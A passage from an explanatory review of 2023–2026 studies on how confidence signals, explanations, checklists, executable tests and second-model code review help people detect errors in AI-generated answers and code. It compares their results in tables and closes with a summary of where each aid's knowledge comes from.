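A confidence figure can also make people more sceptical of all the AI's answers, right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested different aids on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When participants saw the AI's predicted probabilities as well as its answers, they recovered from its errors more often (35.0%, compared with 27.5%). But they also agreed with its right answers less often (55.0%, compared with 62.5%), and their accuracy hardly changed. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar result for marking individual low-confidence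 words in a model's output. The marking reduced over-reliance, but it often took extra time and didn't reliably improve people's judgment of when to rely on the AI.

A reminder of average accuracy can also go out of date. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Users can't be expected to correct an old accuracy figure themselves, so someone has to keep measuring the AI's accuracy.

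The physician trial is good evidence that cues can help experts. A red light may give a non-expert a reason to ask someone else, but it doesn't show her what is wrong.

### Explanations for radiologists

An explanation should help a reviewer because a faulty step may be easier to spot than a faulty conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, with its real mistakes left in.

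| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25 to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

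The ranges in the last column cover cases with sound and faulty explanations.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, and their figures support this when it is compared with a list of five diagnoses. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, so it doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors.

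Part of the advantage over the bare answer probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. There was no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but limiting the analysis to those cases also removed cases in which the format could have made a difference.

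The ranked list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others, even though considering several diagnoses is normal practice. Technical alternatives may have similarly distracted the business users from the pricing flaw.

### Explanations for people who don't know the answer

The radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scans and their own knowledge. An early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), tested AI explanations on 80 crowd workers, who usually had less information to check them against. The workers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. The results are mainly of historical interest because the AI was GPT-3.5.

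Participants judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 74% with the AI's explanation and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. Each claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, participants were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 49% without help and 54% with the passages.

Si and colleagues also showed some participants one argument for each claim and one against it. One true claim said that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it said this was contradicted by Neptune's 14 known moons. A reader can spot that error without knowing any astronomy, because 14 is more than 13. Seeing both arguments reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than with the passages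 alone. Adding the AI's explanation to the passages didn't improve accuracy either.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made the task harder in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by recruiting people who mostly couldn't check the answers. The participants were high-school graduates, who judged AI answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and each group had 25 participants.

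| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments for and against came closest to what a reviewer needs, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that helps people tell the two apart. That claim is too strong, because the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, and with about 200 judgments per group, the differences from the group that saw no explanation could easily be due to chance.

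Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of responses and the two-sided one in 72%.

Explanations did better in the LSAT experiment, where those written by an AI raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People also recovered from the AI's errors more often with explanations than with any other aid, though still less than half the time. Apart from the AI used, one reason for the difference may be that an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text, whereas someone who has never studied the relevant physics can't tell whether a model has used the right equation.

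Access to evidence seems to matter for the same reason. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages of evidence for every claim. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance in this study, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. But a source can seem to support a wrong answer, as some of CORA's did.

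### Lists of error types

A checklist can prompt reviewers to look for errors they could recognise but wouldn't think of. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested this with ten scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and asked an AI system twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of questions about particular kinds of error.

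Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the AI had misinterpreted something in their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a false journal name or author, and did so by chance because the details included their own name. With the list, eight scientists found such details according to the researchers' table, but the researchers name only five in their text.

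For most other errors, the list added little:

| Kind of error | Scientists who found it without the list | Scientists who found it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| An entire paper ignored | 1 | 2 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| A main point missed | 8 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of a paper | 10 | 0 |

The scientists had already found these errors in the first part, so the low numbers at the bottom don't mean that the list made people worse at finding them.

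The study had no group that read the answers a second time without a list, so reviewers may have found some of the additional errors just by rereading. It didn't measure how many errors everyone missed. The system used Mixtral, a fairly small and old model that probably invented citation details more often than current models do.

The largest improvement was for citation errors, which take little expertise to confirm. Anyone can look up an author's name or see that a ten-page article has no page 13. The same list might therefore help non-experts check citations, though this study did not test that.

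Catching other errors on the list requires knowledge that a prompt can't replace. One answer said that a diffractive optic, a component that bends light by diffraction, works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The answer sounded technical and stayed on the subject of optics. A reader prompted to check technical explanations would still have to know, or find out, how the device works.

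A checklist also covers only the problems its authors thought of. While commenting freely, the NASA scientists found invented equations and false technical claims, which the original list didn't include as separate types. For a web application, an item such as "Can one customer open another customer's invoice?" would alert a beginner to a danger she didn't know about, but the list wouldn't help her find dangers it leaves out.

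### Tests that state what was intended

Some errors are impossible to identify from the output alone, however much the reviewer knows. Suppose an AI writes this function for a tax of 10% on income up to 20,000 and 30% above that:

```python
def tax(income):
    if income <= 20_000:
        return income * 0.10
    return income * 0.30
```

For an income of 30,000, the function returns 9,000. If each rate applies only to the income in its own band, the answer should be 10% of 20,000 plus 30% of 10,000, or 5,000. Most reviewers would suspect a mistake, because income taxes usually work by band, but some charges apply a single rate to the whole amount. The code is wrong only if the client wanted each rate limited to its band, and a reviewer can't tell that from the code.

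Zietsman (2026) tested how AI reviewers handle such cases. In each of three small experiments, he planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had AI models review each function five times without telling them what it was supposed to do. He also wrote examples of correct behaviour that a computer could run as tests. For the tax function, such an example would be that an income of 30,000 leads to a tax of 5,000.

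In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong boundary or a missing leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, each bug broke a rule from a particular field, and the results depended on how many clues the code contained.

In all five reviews, Claude caught code that applied a flat tax rate instead of a tiered one. The function's name, `apply_tiered_tax`, probably helped, and Zietsman notes that the mistake is also visible in the arithmetic. Claude also caught an insurance calculation that always divided the yearly premium by 365. In a leap year, 183 days of cover at a yearly premium of $732 costs $366 if the insurer counts the actual days, but $367 if the program divides by 365. A fixed 365 is a familiar warning sign to programmers, so Claude could suspect a fault without knowing the contract, although the code would be correct if the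 contract specified 365.

In five reviews, Claude never found the bug in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points. The code used a straight line, while the bond market's convention uses logarithms. Each time, Claude questioned whether the data were in order and then said the code was correct. Zietsman had to repeat this experiment because comments in his original code stated the correct rules, so Claude only had to compare the comments with the code.

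The tests caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when he wrote the tests, whereas a team has to think of the right cases in advance. The experiments still show that once someone has put a rule into a test, finding the bug no longer depends on what the reviewer knows.

People who can't program can supply some of the rules for checking code. An accountant may not be able to read the code that calculates a tax but still know that the tax on 30,000 should be 5,000. An AI can turn her example into a test, though someone has to confirm that the test matches what she meant. If she is wrong about the tax, correct code will fail the test.

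### When one model reviews another

Many companies now use AI to review AI-written code. A second reviewer helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If each reviewer independently finds half of the errors, a quarter of the errors will get past both (0.5 × 0.5). If both miss the same half, the second review adds nothing.

Zietsman's third experiment used four reviewers from three model families and five rules from specialised fields. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Google's Gemini caught it in all five reviews. Claude missed it every time and stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A developer who knew no aviation rules might have found this more convincing than a review that didn't mention the rule.

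A second model can therefore supply a fact that the first one lacks. But in 20 reviews, none of the four found a violation of the medical coding rule that external-cause codes, such as those for accidents, can't be a patient's main diagnosis. Two of the four were based on Anthropic's models, so the panel was less varied than it looks, and five planted bugs are too few to show how common such shared gaps are.

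In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used a larger set of 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected.

The improvement may not have come from using different models. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so GPT-5.4 may just have been better at the task. The data on Claude's reviews also have problems. Song excluded one set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and has no original model output for the rest.

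Other evidence also suggests that models share blind spots. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike. If this also holds for code review, better models may find more errors individually but add less to each other's reviews.

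The evidence is mixed on whether telling an AI reviewer what the user wanted helps it find errors. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request slightly improved the results of the two weaker outside models and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. A request like "write a billing module" may not contain the rule that matters. Zietsman cites research in which models often rejected correct code when they compared it with written requirements. A test avoids this problem because it compares the result with a definite answer.

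Neither Song nor Zietsman gave the AI reviews to people. A developer who receives such reviews has to decide which comments are right. In the fuel reserve example, she would have had to choose between Claude's confidently stated rule and Gemini's objection to it. An expert could settle this from memory, while a non-expert would need to look up the regulation, which she could do once she saw that the models disagreed.

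### Who supplies the missing knowledge

Each aid brings in knowledge from somewhere, and leaves the reviewer with a different task:

| Aid | Where the knowledge comes from | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | The models that rate the answer | Find the error or ask someone who can |
| Explanation | Usually the same model that gave the answer | Compare the steps with evidence or her own knowledge |
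| Source passage | The author of the source | Judge whether it settles the question |
| Checklist | The people who wrote the list | Carry out each check |
| Test | Someone who knows the right result | Think of cases that nobody has tested |
| AI reviewer | What the model learned in training, plus any rules it receives | Decide which comments are right |

None of these studies shows that an aid brings non-experts to expert level at finding errors. Most tested only experts or only laypeople, so the two groups were never given the same faulty output. Better accuracy with an AI's help isn't enough to show that non-experts can find errors as well as experts. The crowd workers who read GPT-3.5's explanations were right 74% of the time, but they would have matched GPT-3.5's own accuracy of 78% by always agreeing with it.

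Palod and colleagues come closest to a comparison, because participants reported how well they knew each problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and 59% with the most helpful one, the model's full reasoning. On problems whose answer they said they knew, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation. The best explanation therefore closed only about a third of the gap between 47% and 80%. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers chose them because they knew little, so the 80% figure is probably based on few answers and doesn't describe real experts.

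Automatic checks can catch particular errors equally well for experts and non-experts. A registry lookup blocks an unregistered package name for a beginner as reliably as for a senior engineer, and the accountant's test catches the flat tax rate no matter who runs it. But the accountant could supply that test only because she was an expert on tax. Someone who knew neither tax nor programming wouldn't have known to ask for it.
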